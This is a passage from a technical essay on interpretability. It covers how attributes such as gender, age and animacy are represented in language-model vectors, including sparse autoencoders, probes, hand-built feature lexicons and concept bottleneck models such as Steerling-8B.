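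Agreement is much lower in autoencoders with more features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8 per cent of features in autoencoders with 512 features, but only 54.5 per cent in those with 32,768. Common features also match more closely than rare ones. On Pythia 160M, Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features, ranging from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most common. They chose the training settings that gave the most agreement, so 0.80 is a favourable figure.

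A feature that doesn't reappear when an autoencoder is retrained may still help cover a region of the space that does. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent reappeared in 5 per cent of them or fewer. The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the space.

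They reproduced this with artificial vectors. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions in 32 dimensions, and another 20 lay in a single plane. The first group reappeared in almost every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. An autoencoder can therefore find the plane that contains gender and age but divide it into different directions each time. In that case we should compare planes rather than single directions between runs.

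Checking stability also helps identify features that only look meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues found few stable features in a GPT-2 with random weights, although automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar weakness in standard tests by keeping parts of an autoencoder random or close to their random starting values. On real language models, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 when single features served as probes, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders.

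However, stable features need not match the generator's attributes. If female words tend to occur near adult words, a principal component that mixes gender and age will appear in every run because the mixture comes from the text. Runs can also disagree even when their features are accurate. Song and colleagues gave an autoencoder 160 features to represent 80 true ones. The best matches had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77 because each run learned different extra features.

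### Reading an attribute and showing that a model uses it

A probe can find an attribute that has no effect on the model's predictions. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers that had learned artificial languages. They often found interpretable features, but those that correlated with a property of the input did not always affect the model's computation.

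To test whether a model uses an attribute, researchers can remove it from the model's vectors while the model runs and measure how much the predictions change. Many remove only the direction a probe has found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) showed that this often leaves the attribute in place. In a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, a probe read the depth with perfect accuracy. After Jiang removed that probe's direction, a new probe was just as accurate.

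Suppose a vector stores gender twice, as (1, 1) for female words and (−1, −1) for male words, and a probe uses only the first number. Setting that number to zero leaves gender in the second. If later layers use the first number, the model's predictions will get worse even though gender is still available. If they use only the second, the predictions won't change, and we might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use gender.

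Jiang therefore removed one direction after another, fitting a new probe each time, until no linear probe could do better than chance. In two pretrained models, removing all of these directions reduced relative accuracy by 71 and 89 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3 per cent. On a task that required tracking whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, removing a single direction from the pretrained model Mamba lowered its accuracy by only 0.02 per cent, but removing the whole set eliminated almost all of it.

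We could do the same with the shoe grammar by removing every linearly readable trace of gender from a middle layer after the model has processed "the girl lost". If the pronoun prediction depends on that information, the probabilities of "her" and "his" should each move towards one half. Removing random directions instead should hardly change them. If the model still predicts the correct pronoun, it may be using a nonlinear trace of gender, which Jiang's method doesn't remove, or information from another position in the sentence.

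## What hand-built feature spaces assume about words

A model may fail a test for an attribute because the attribute describes words poorly. Anyone who builds a feature space by hand makes assumptions about how words differ. For example, *Hard-Coding Neural Computation*, a LessWrong post by MadHatter, describes small language networks in which MadHatter chose every number by hand, including the word vectors.

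### A lexicon written by hand

In MadHatter's lexicon, each axis stands for one feature, and a word's vector is the sum of its features. These are some of the entries, with the abbreviations written out:

| Word | Features |
|---|---|
| he | masculine, nominative, singular, third person, pronoun |
| she | feminine, nominative, singular, third person, pronoun |
| her | feminine, genitive, accusative, singular, third person, pronoun |
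| cat | cat, singular, noun |
| mat | mat, singular, noun |
| sat | sit, verb, past tense, needs an agent |

A few features are enough to describe all the pronouns, and "he" and "she" differ only in gender. Content words are harder to describe. The lexicon has no list of properties that together define a cat, so "cat" gets its own feature. If we added "girl" and "woman" in the same way, each would have its own feature plus "singular" and "noun". "Girl" would then be as similar to "mat" as to "woman", with a cosine of 2/3 in both cases. MadHatter acknowledges that features of meaning should overlap in a smaller space, but treats them as perpendicular for now.

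Because each feature has a fixed meaning, MadHatter can define rules that refer to specific features. In one example, an attention head matches an adjective with a noun it could modify. In "She saw a red apple", the head matches "red" with "apple", and "red" gains a feature called "licensed". In "She saw a red", there is no noun to match, so "red" doesn't gain the feature, and later layers can reject the sentence because it is missing.

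MadHatter used rules like this to build transformers that translated about 150 English sentences into French and judged whether a couple of hundred sentences were grammatical. A small recurrent network rated how positive or negative a sentence was, and the post lists 14 examples. Its separate lexicon gives "good", "great" and "funny" the same vector. MadHatter warns that such networks do best on sentences their programmer has already studied, and the post gives no results for other sentences.

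These networks show what a computer can do with hand-chosen features, but training might not produce anything similar. A commenter on *Teaser*, MadHatter's earlier post about the project, once set a network's weights by hand for a simple grid-based task. Training with gradient descent on the same task later produced a very different algorithm.

### Independent attributes

If every attribute has its own perpendicular axis, we can change one without affecting the others. But in human ratings like those that Osgood collected in the 1950s, attributes are correlated. For example, words that people consider soft also tend to seem kind. Ratings on dozens of scales mostly reflect three underlying factors: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

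Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether language models have the same structure. They used a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, averaging 24 ratings per word on each scale. They excluded words that the models split into several tokens, and scales that were unreliable, were too similar to others or had too few antonyms. This left 301 words and 28 scales.

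They estimated a direction for each scale from ten seed pairs of antonyms and scored each word by the cosine between its embedding and that direction. In three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, the scores correlated with human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale, so a direction accounted for 9 to 49 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Llama and Qwen models gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

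The models also reproduced the relationships between scales. Kozlowski and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of scales, once from the survey and once from the scores in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The correlation between the two sets was 0.82.

The scores could be correlated even if the directions were perpendicular, because most soft things in the vocabulary happened to be kind, so Kozlowski and colleagues also measured the angles between the directions. Many pairs of directions had cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, well above the 0.03 or so typical of random directions in 1,000 dimensions. The more correlated two scales were in the survey, the closer their directions tended to be in the model (the correlation was 0.76).

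In a principal component analysis of the 28 scores, the first three components explained 40 to 55 per cent of the variance. If the scales were independent, three components would explain about 11 per cent, or roughly 17 per cent after allowing for chance correlations among 301 words. In the Gemma models, the first component was evaluation, the second ran from "plain" to "spicy" and matched vividness better than potency, and the third was approximately activity. About half of the variance lay outside these three components, so replacing the 28 scales with three numbers would lose considerable information.

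Kozlowski and colleagues then changed words' embeddings to see whether the overlap affects what a model does. They moved a word's embedding by 35 per cent of its length along one scale, restored its original length, and asked the model about a different scale. For example, they moved "winter" towards "beautiful" and asked the model whether winter was more kind or cruel.

Suppose "winter" starts at zero on both scales, and the cosine between the scales' directions is 0.3. After the change, its score should be 0.33 for beauty and 0.10 for kindness. If the directions were perpendicular, its kindness score would stay at zero. As predicted, the side effects in the models' answers were roughly proportional to the cosine. In the smallest model, these effects averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales.

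A hand-built table with perpendicular axes would avoid these side effects, but it would also lose a benefit of overlap. Kozlowski and colleagues cite a 1986 argument by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart that overlapping representations let a network generalise automatically. If the vectors for soft and kind things overlap, what a network learns about one can carry over to the other.

### Equal weights

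When every feature is either 0 or 1, every feature has the same influence on how similar two words are. In MadHatter's lexicon, "she" shares four features with "he" and four with "her", but "he" has five features in total and "her" has six, so the cosine is 0.80 between "she" and "he" and 0.73 between "she" and "her". Whether "she" should be closer to "he" depends on how much gender matters compared with grammatical case, and the designer has given both the same weight without deciding whether they matter equally.

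Learned vectors vary much more along some directions than others. Kozlowski and colleagues also tried whitening, which gives all directions the same spread and removes the correlations between them. This lowered the average correlation between the models' scores and human ratings by about 20 per cent. Because whitening makes both changes at once, we can't tell how much of the drop came from equalising the spread.

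Text also contains much more information about some attributes than others. In 2016, the neuroscientist Jeffrey Binder and colleagues published a feature space of 65 attributes, chosen to match functional divisions in the brain, with ratings from 0 to 6 for 535 words. *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models* (Utsumi, 2018) used simple neural networks and linear maps to predict these ratings from word vectors. Each word was tested with a map fitted to all the others.

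With the best vectors, the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings averaged 0.63. It was generally above 0.7 for attributes related to causes, social life, thought and attention. Most sensory, motor, spatial and temporal attributes were harder to predict, although some, such as shape and texture, were as easy to predict as the abstract ones. Emotions were also harder than social and cognitive attributes.

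Larger models still had trouble with sensory attributes. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,442 concepts. A summary from Hong Kong Polytechnic University reports that the models were least like people on attributes related to movement, and that GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images, did better than two text-only models. These models are now several generations old, so current ones may be closer to people. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), says models can learn about emotion from language alone, which differs from Utsumi's result. Xu, Peng and colleagues asked models for ratings, while Utsumi predicted ratings from word vectors, so the improvement might come from the method as well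 as the models.

The measure of success can also affect which attributes look hard to predict. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, fitted linear probes for Binder's attributes using 155 concrete nouns. For most models, "angry" was the easiest attribute and "sound" the hardest, though "sound" was one of the sensory attributes that Utsumi predicted well. Oneata and colleagues measured the size of errors, while Utsumi measured whether words came out in the right order. Almost all concrete objects probably have low ratings for anger, so a probe can keep its errors small by always guessing a low number. Ratings for sound probably vary much more. On average, the text-only model Gemma had slightly smaller errors (0.67) than the best image model (0.71), so learning from images isn't always an advantage, even when many of the attributes are sensory.

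The importance of an attribute also varies from word to word. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 language models to list four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, as people had done in an earlier experiment. They sorted the answers into four categories: sensory and motor experience, emotions and internal states, social life, and associations between words. They checked whether the models used each category for the same nouns as people did.

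The best model had an average correlation of 0.38 with people, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. Models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did. When the researchers instead asked models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, the gap between the best model and people was only about 0.1. So a model can give nearly human ratings for an attribute without using it for the words where people find it important. A table of ratings also leaves out how much each attribute matters for each word, unless its designer records that in a second table.

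### A value for every word

The designer of a feature table has to put something in the gender cell for "stone". One solution is to enter zero whenever an attribute doesn't apply. *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses four language models to rate words on Binder's 65 attributes. The system gives zeros to all articles, prepositions and auxiliary verbs, so "the" and "of" have identical vectors. This does little harm in a study of how the brain responds to meaning, but a model with only these vectors could not learn that different words follow "the" and "of".

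Another solution is to ask people how relevant an attribute is, as Binder's ratings do, so that every word can have a sensible rating. Utsumi points out that these ratings measure how salient an attribute is, which may differ from its value. The two are the same for brightness, but a lemon and a fire engine could both get a 6 for colour, and the ratings would not show that one is yellow and the other red. If we rated the relevance of gender, "man" and "woman" could have the same score.

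A third approach is to let people list whatever properties come to mind and treat any unlisted property as absent. The psychologist Ken McRae and colleagues did this for 541 things in 2005. In their data, tigers have teeth but cats don't, presumably because people thought of teeth only for tigers. A property can therefore be missing because it is false, because it makes no sense for that word, or because nobody mentioned it.

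Oneata and colleagues filled the gaps by having GPT-4o decide whether each of 278 properties applied to each of 1,854 things. The number of things marked "taste good" rose from 28 to 335, partly because the list of things was longer, but the proportion also rose, from about 5 to 18 per cent. The original data had treated many tasty foods as not tasting good. A probe trained on it would have learned from those wrong labels, and a researcher might have blamed the model's vectors for the resulting errors.

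### One line per attribute

A single column for an attribute puts all words in one order. A model may instead arrange an ordered attribute along a curve, as with the vectors for months and years. People also disagree about how to order words by animacy.

Linguists often rank words by animacy, based on how languages treat them. One common ranking puts "I" first, followed by "you", other people, animals and finally objects. English grammar is also sensitive to animacy, since "John's book" sounds more natural than "the book of John". But people's ratings of how alive things are don't always follow this ranking. When researchers asked 126 students to rate nouns on a 100-point scale, "dog", "giraffe" and "squirrel" scored above 95. So did "baby" and "mother", but "teacher" and "queen" scored about 90, similar to "worm" and "fly". In a larger study with 1,200 nouns, animals scored higher than humans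 on being alive, able to reproduce and likely to move.

Li (2025) compared both rankings with the vectors of two older models, BERT and GPT-2, in *Embedding derived animacy rankings offer insights into the sources of grammatical animacy*. Li started with 50 nouns each for humans, animals and objects, plus 31 pronouns, and averaged each word's contextual representations over up to 30 sentences. Li then defined the animacy direction in each layer as the average animal vector minus the average object vector.

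In every layer of BERT, animals scored highest for animacy, then humans, then objects, as in the human ratings. GPT-2 gave the same order in all layers except the last, but the difference between animals and humans was not statistically reliable in the middle layers. Pronouns generally scored lower than nouns for people, which also contradicts the grammatical ranking. One exception was "I", which scored higher than any other word in layers 3 to 11 of GPT-2.

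Li interprets the results as evidence that word vectors follow human perception more closely than grammar. However, the choice of direction may have favoured animals. Suppose humans and animals are equally animate, but the vectors also have a second number for how closely a word is associated with people. Objects get 0.5 on it, because people make and use many of them:

| Group | Animacy | Association with people | Score using animals minus objects | Score using humans minus objects |
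|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Humans | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Objects | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Animals come first if we define the animacy direction by comparing animals with objects, but humans come first if we use humans instead. Both directions mix animacy with some of the second attribute. To support Li's conclusion, the order would have to stay the same when humans help to define the direction.

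Li suggests that animacy may have several parts, such as mobility, with words ranked differently on each. If so, a designer could replace the animacy column with separate columns for being alive, being able to move and being human, each with its own rule in the generator.

### The same value in every context

Most tables give a word one value for each attribute, whatever sentence it appears in. Kolling and colleagues tested this assumption with 921 people and 323 pairs of a word and an attribute. Some people rated the word by itself, while others rated it in a sentence designed to make the attribute seem weaker or stronger. For example, "knife" suggests harm more strongly in a sentence about someone cutting himself than in one about chopping vegetables.

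| Context | Average human rating (0–6) | Average model rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence meant to lower the rating | 2.67 | 1.58 |
| Word alone | 3.23 | 2.18 |
| Sentence meant to raise the rating | 4.23 | 3.54 |

The average human rating changed by about a quarter of the scale between the two kinds of sentence. The language models gave lower ratings than people but followed the same pattern. A language model wrote the sentences to change the ratings, so ratings probably vary less in ordinary text. The variation still matters for real language. When seven people listened to stories in a brain scanner, ratings that took the preceding words into account predicted their brain activity better than ratings of the words in isolation.

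Ambiguous words create a bigger problem, because a hand-built feature space normally gives each word only one set of values. People experience a wooden table and a data table very differently, but both would get the same values for "table". Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, collected ratings for 112 ambiguous words, each in four sentences. People rated how strongly they experienced what the word referred to through six senses and five parts of the body. They found that ratings of words in isolation probably describe the more common meaning. Ratings differed more between contexts for words with unrelated meanings, such as "bat", than for words with related meanings.

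A learned embedding is also the same in every context, but it can contain information about several uses of a word, and the model's layers can then use whatever fits the context. MadHatter's entry for "her" is a small example, because it includes both the genitive of "her shoes" and the accusative of "I saw her". A single rating for how strongly we experience a "table" through touch doesn't give the layers separate values for furniture and data. An average of the two would be too low for furniture and too high for data.

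### A complete list

A table of gender, age and animacy doesn't record that we write "an uncle" but "a boy". A next-token model has to learn this, because it should give "boy" a very low probability after "an". Its vectors therefore need information about how words begin, which few people would include when describing what the words mean.

In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) looked for such information in the input embeddings of RoBERTa. They divided the model's 50,265 tokens into 200 clusters of similar vectors and read through each one. They set aside 74 clusters, mostly because these contained only symbols and pieces of words or were dedicated to a few specific tokens. Of the remaining 126, they listed 67 as clear examples of grouping by meaning, including clusters for family members, clothing and stages of life.

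Other clusters depended on the form of words. Some contained only capitalised words, only adverbs, or only words ending in "-ing" or "-ed". First names such as "Michael" and "John" appeared in two different clusters, one for tokens with a space before them and one for tokens without. To a person these are the same names, but the model has a separate token for each form, and the two forms occur in different positions in text.

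Meaning and form can also occupy different parts of the same vector. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested analogies using contextual representations from Llama 2 7B. With the original vectors, at most about 50 per cent of analogies between countries and capitals worked. Transforming the vectors with the weights of attention heads that copy a word's meaning raised accuracy considerably. For pairs like "code" and "coding", using the heads that copy text word for word raised accuracy from about 30 to 80 per cent. Feucht and colleagues also cite research showing that Llama 3.2 represents how words sound, although it was trained only on written words.

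Word frequency and token length are also easy to leave out of a feature table, but learned vectors reflect both, and either can confound a probe for another attribute.

### What human scales get right

Despite these problems, human ratings contain information about what models learn. From the survey alone, Kozlowski and colleagues could have predicted well which scales would have overlapping directions in Gemma, and therefore which changes would have side effects. This would be very unlikely if the scales were unrelated to how the model organises words.

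Sparse autoencoders extract features from a model that nobody chose in advance. Chlapanis and colleagues searched such features in two Gemma 3 models for ones that followed human ratings, and found some for sensory and motor experience and for social life. When they strengthened one of these features, the model listed more properties of the matching kind. The models therefore contain something close to these human categories and can use it, even though they don't choose the same categories as people when listing properties freely.

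Probes give weaker support, because they may detect a broader category instead of the attribute in their name. Everything that tastes good is food, so a probe can predict taste fairly well by recognising food. Oneata and colleagues checked for this possibility and found that, in almost all the trained models, probes did better on properties that belonged mostly to one category, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6. To test for taste itself, we would need to check whether a probe can separate pleasant foods from unpleasant ones.

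A hand-built table can help a researcher design this kind of test by identifying words that differ in one attribute but match in the others. It can also suggest names for directions found in a model. If the results don't fit the table, the researcher can revise it, for example by splitting animacy into two columns or adding a column for word frequency.

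## What happens when a hand-built space is put inside a model

When a table of hand-chosen attributes replaces a trained model's embeddings, the model may no longer predict well, and the named dimensions may lose the meanings their designer gave them. Even if the dimensions keep those meanings, the model may not rely on them when it predicts. A model can have some of these problems without the others, and the ways of building attributes into a model differ mainly in which of these problems they prevent.

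### Why a direct swap fails

Consider a small model whose training placed gender along the direction (0.5, 0.866) and age at right angles to it, along (−0.866, 0.5). A later layer computes gender as 0.5 times the first number plus 0.866 times the second. In the hand-built table, the first number is gender and the second is age. If we put that table in place of the learned one and leave the layer alone, we get this:

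| Word | Learned vector | Layer's output | Hand-built vector | Layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | (−0.366, 1.366) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1.366 |
| man | (−1.366, −0.366) | −1 | (−1, 1) | 0.366 |
| girl | (1.366, 0.366) | 1 | (1, −1) | −0.366 |
| boy | (0.366, −1.366) | −1 | (−1, −1) | −1.366 |

The sign of the output now gives the word's age instead of its gender. If an output of 1 made "her" 98 per cent likely in the shoe grammar before the swap, and the log-odds are proportional to the output, then after the swap the model gives "her" a probability of 81 per cent after "the man lost" and 19 per cent after "the girl lost".

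The new table contains gender exactly, in a column of its own, but the layer's weights have not changed to match the new coordinates.

### What a linear map can repair

We can keep the layer and translate the table instead. Write h(w) for a word's hand-built vector and e(w) for its learned one. Linear regression finds the matrix A and constant b that minimise

Σ |A h(w) + b − e(w)|²,

where the sum runs over the words. In the example, b is zero and A is [[0.5, −0.866], [0.866, 0.5]], a rotation by 60 degrees. It sends "girl" from (1, −1) to (1.366, 0.366), and the layer's output for "girl" is 1 again.

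Three of the four words determine this map, because it has six unknown numbers and each word supplies two equations. The fourth word tests whether the map fits. If the learned step from "man" to "woman" differed from the step from "boy" to "girl", no map of this form could fit all four words.

The map cannot restore differences that the hand-built table leaves out. "Girl" and "schoolgirl" are both female and young, so they have the same row, and any function of that row, even a nonlinear one that multiplies gender by age, gives them the same vector. Giving both words the average of their two learned vectors minimizes the squared error.

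Doing the same to the unembeddings raises the loss by an amount we can calculate. If "girl" and "schoolgirl" have the same unembedding, the model must always give them equal probability. If "girl" is nine times as common in every context, this adds an average of 0.37 nats to the loss per occurrence of either word.

A designer could give each word its own column, as MadHatter did for "cat". The map could then reproduce every learned vector, but only because it would contain a freely chosen vector for each word, which would make it an embedding table again. The gender column would also be unnecessary, since the word columns could supply the gender step. The swapped model would perform as well as the original, but it might not use the gender column, even though that column would still mean gender.

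### Hand-built features as a starting point

Training can also begin with the hand-built features in place, so that the later layers learn to use them. Makarevich (2025), in *Features-based embedding or Feature-grounding*, tried this with BERT's vocabulary and eight features, including part of speech, grammatical person, positive or negative connotation, and whether a word has many meanings.

In a preliminary stage of training, Makarevich adjusted the embeddings until a fixed matrix converted each one into its feature values, rather than reserving a coordinate for each feature. Another part of the loss controlled the distances between words. To reduce conflicts between words with similar features, Makarevich rotated the matrix by a different angle for each token, which allows "girl" and "schoolgirl" to have different vectors. But because the rotation changes how a feature is read from each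 token, the feature need not have a direction that all words share.

Small BERT-style classifiers then started from these embeddings and were trained on film reviews, news topics or question types. Makarevich swapped the embedding tables of separately trained classifiers to see whether they were compatible. Swaps between a shorter and a longer training run usually did little harm and sometimes improved performance. A question-type classifier also kept part of its performance when given a news classifier's embedding table.

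Makarevich concludes that the features gave the models a common internal structure. The models may also share structure because their embedding tables started from the same values and changed little during training. Ordinary classifiers that all start from one random table would be a good control. We would have to read part of speech and connotation from the embeddings again after training to find out whether the features kept their meaning.

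There is no general reason for a feature to stay where the designer put it. Each correction during training changes whichever numbers reduce the error, whatever they stood for at the start. A designer can hold the first number near its intended value by adding a penalty such as

λ [e₁(w) − gender(w)]²

to the loss, where λ sets its strength. The first number will then go on meaning gender. However, the other numbers remain free to encode gender too, so the layers can learn to ignore the first.

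### Frozen input vectors

Instead of adding a penalty, a designer can freeze the embedding table and train only the rest of the model. The input coordinates then keep their meaning, and the layers have to adapt to them. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) froze vectors that are pictures of the tokens' spelling and contain no information about meaning.

To make them, Bochkov drew each token in a standard font, placing the characters of longer tokens side by side, and resized the drawing to a square of, for example, 32 by 32 pixels. Principal component analysis turned the pixels into a vector of 1,024 numbers, which Bochkov scaled to length 1. Because a 32 by 32 drawing also has 1,024 pixels, the analysis discards nothing and only centres and rotates the data. No coordinate then stands for a single pixel, but the coordinates together still determine the drawing,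 apart from its overall scale.

Bochkov trained transformers with frozen embeddings and up to 0.5 billion parameters on about 9 billion tokens, and compared them with models that had the same architecture but trainable embeddings. The loss curves were nearly identical. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, one model with frozen embeddings scored 22.29 and its trainable counterpart scored 11.37.

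Bochkov attributes the gap to interference between spelling and meaning, since trainable embeddings have to represent both. But both models scored below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. Scores this low probably reflect how the models produced answers more than what they had learned. The loss curves are better evidence, but they support only the narrower conclusion that small transformers can learn to predict text without meaningful input vectors.

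In a plot of the frozen vectors, tokens grouped by length and other properties of their form. Trained embeddings from a larger model showed loose groups for numbers, professions and animals. Any grouping by meaning in the frozen models therefore has to arise in the layers. For this, the table mainly needs to give different tokens different vectors. Pictures of spelling do so, but a table of gender, age and animacy gives some tokens the same vector. The experiment doesn't show whether the models use the shapes of letters or treat each picture as an arbitrary code for its token.

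### Features in place of tokens

Another option is to remove the tokens from the input. *Parse2Vec* (2026) proposes parsing the text, giving each grammatical or semantic feature an embedding, and representing each word as the sum of its features' embeddings. The author tests these inputs on predicting masked words.

If a word's input vector is the sum of learned vectors for its features, and those features include gender and age, the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "boy" to "girl" whatever the training data contain. Both steps are the vector for "female" minus the vector for "male". Training still determines these vectors, so the directions for gender and age need not be perpendicular or line up with an axis. Words with identical features share a vector unless the word's own identity is one of the features.

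Unlike a fixed table, a parser can assign different features to "her" in "her shoes" and "I saw her", but it needs the surrounding words to do so. A model that predicts masked words has text on both sides of the gap, whereas a next-token model would have to parse unfinished sentences, whose structure may change with the next word.

### Named concepts inside a language model

Concept bottleneck models put the named dimensions inside the network, whereas the methods so far act on the input. The training data include labels for both the chosen concepts and the final answer. The network is trained to predict the concepts first, then compute its answer from those predictions.

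The largest test of this idea on language is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The model fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of strictly predicting the next token, but they also trained small next-token models with the same concept module.

The module sits between the last transformer layer and the unembeddings. It splits the final vector h into three parts:

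h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, is a sum of vectors for about 33,000 named concepts, each multiplied by the model's estimate that the concept is present. The second, û, is a similar sum over about 100,000 unnamed dimensions. The residual, ε, is the rest of h. Since the unembeddings act linearly on h̄, each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from k̂, û and ε.

When the model uses its own concept estimates and keeps the whole residual, the parts add up to h again, so the module blocks no information. Its value then depends on how training divides h among the parts. One loss compares the named concepts with labels that a separate annotation model assigned to passages. These labels don't identify which token expresses a concept, so the loss uses a combined estimate that the concept appears somewhere in the passage. If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5,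 the combined estimate is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Another loss trains the unnamed part to fill in what the named part misses, and a third penalizes correlations between the two. Training also removes parts of the residual at random to reduce the model's dependence on it.

#### The cost in performance

Madsen and colleagues trained models of several sizes with and without the module, using amounts of compute that varied a thousandfold. The module made the models slightly worse, by roughly the same amount at every scale. It contains about 89 per cent of all parameters in a model with 10 million, but only about 4 per cent in Steerling-8B, so it harms the smallest models most.

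Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks. Six older open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, ranged from 48.2 to 67.3 per cent, with an average of 57.8. Steerling-8B is therefore competitive with them, but the models also differ in their data and training methods, so this comparison doesn't isolate the module's effect on performance. The paired small models are better evidence of that effect.

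The residual also matters to performance. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design that had only named and unnamed concepts, with no residual. Madsen and colleagues later left the residual out of a model with about 1 billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, fell from 0.36 to 0.31, and they kept the residual. Removing it after training may do less harm. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports only small effects on several benchmarks.

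#### How much bypasses the named dimensions

The named part, the unnamed part and the residual each contribute to a token's score. Madsen and colleagues add up the absolute values of these contributions and call the share from the named and unnamed parts together the concept contribution. It averages 0.876 for Steerling-8B, so the residual supplies about an eighth of the total.

This number doesn't measure how much of the score passes through the named concepts. If the named part contributes 1 to a score, the unnamed part 3 and the residual 1, concept contribution is 0.8, although only a fifth of the score comes from the named part. Using absolute values can also hide cancellation. If the three contributions are 10, −10 and 1, the measure is 0.95, even though the first two cancel and the whole score comes from the residual.

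Some of the unnamed dimensions were easy to interpret. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), they include British spelling, typing errors, broken characters and the word for "you" in six languages. A list of 33,000 concepts had missed all of these, which suggests that a table with three columns would miss far more.

### Whether the names stay accurate

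A concept can match its labels perfectly and still carry other information. Suppose the model's estimate for "female" is 0.99 for "woman" and 0.95 for "girl". Both are close to the correct value of 1, but a later layer could amplify the 0.04 difference and recover age from the "female" dimension.

Concept leakage occurs when a model's concept stores information beyond what its name describes. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that stores the name of a basketball team in its concept "young", because the team helps it predict that a person is male. Leakage doesn't necessarily lower accuracy and can raise it, so a designer who monitors only performance won't notice it.

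One way to detect leakage is to retrain a model on meaningless labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does this by shuffling the concept labels among the training images. The labels are then unrelated to the image or its class, so a model that predicts through the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance. On a task with ten classes, chance is 10 per cent, and higher accuracy indicates leakage. For the person words, we could shuffle the rows of the attribute table and train again. If the model still chose the right pronoun using only the named columns, those columns would contain information other than the attributes they name.

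Leakage is more likely when the named concepts are too few for the task. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists extra unsupervised concepts and side channels among the remedies. These give the model another place to encode information it needs, but they also let it bypass the named concepts, so it will probably rely on them less.

Steerling-8B takes the open approach, and some evidence suggests that its concept names fit. Madsen and colleagues showed people lists of words that occur unusually often with a concept. Of 303 responses covering 100 concepts, 55 per cent rated the words as a recognisable concept and 17 per cent as noise. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, people rated the fit of the automatic names at 3.98 out of 5 and that of names written by other people at 3.50. A language model gave the names an average of 3.77 out of 5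 for how well they matched the tokens whose scores each concept's vector raises most.

These tests check whether a concept encodes the attribute it is named after, but they can't show that it encodes nothing else. Madsen and colleagues themselves describe a hypothetical "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The model would correctly report the concept's effect on the output, but the concept's name would be incomplete. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), which compares many interpretable designs, notes that such models use a training loss, not the architecture, to give concepts their intended meaning. The reliability of that meaning therefore depends on the quality of the labels and how well training succeeds.

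### Whether the model relies on the named dimensions

The natural way to test whether a model relies on a named dimension is to change that dimension and see how the output changes. *The Standard Interpretable Model* does this for groups of related concepts and measures the probability of words associated with each group. In Steerling-8B, suppressing a group brought this probability close to zero, and injecting it raised the probability to about the level of an ordinary concept bottleneck. This was the largest difference between suppression and injection among the models compared, but the methods differed. The researchers added concept vectors to early transformer layers in Steerling-8B, while in the other models they changed only the concept activations.

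Adding a concept's vector to early layers assumes that those layers use the same coordinates as the module at the end. That assumption failed in the swap example, and it caused problems for Madsen and colleagues after the main phase of training. For roughly a third of the concepts, mainly rarer ones, no injection strength raised the model's own estimate of the concept. They attribute this to the absence of such injections during training.

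They then added short training phases in which they injected concepts and rewarded the model for responding. By the end of this stage, which also included 150 billion tokens of ordinary training, the average score for expressing a chosen concept had risen from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and text quality from 0.97 to 1.06. The model became easier to control, but it had been trained to respond to injected concepts, so its responses are weak evidence that it uses those concepts the same way when nobody intervenes.

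An outside test on a practical task was less encouraging. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling-8B descriptions of medical cases and checked whether it recognised the urgent ones. Among 132 urgent cases written by a physician, it had missed 85 and recognised 47. For each case, they changed the 20 named concepts most associated with that kind of hazard:

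| Intervention | Missed cases corrected | Recognised cases lost |
|---|---|---|
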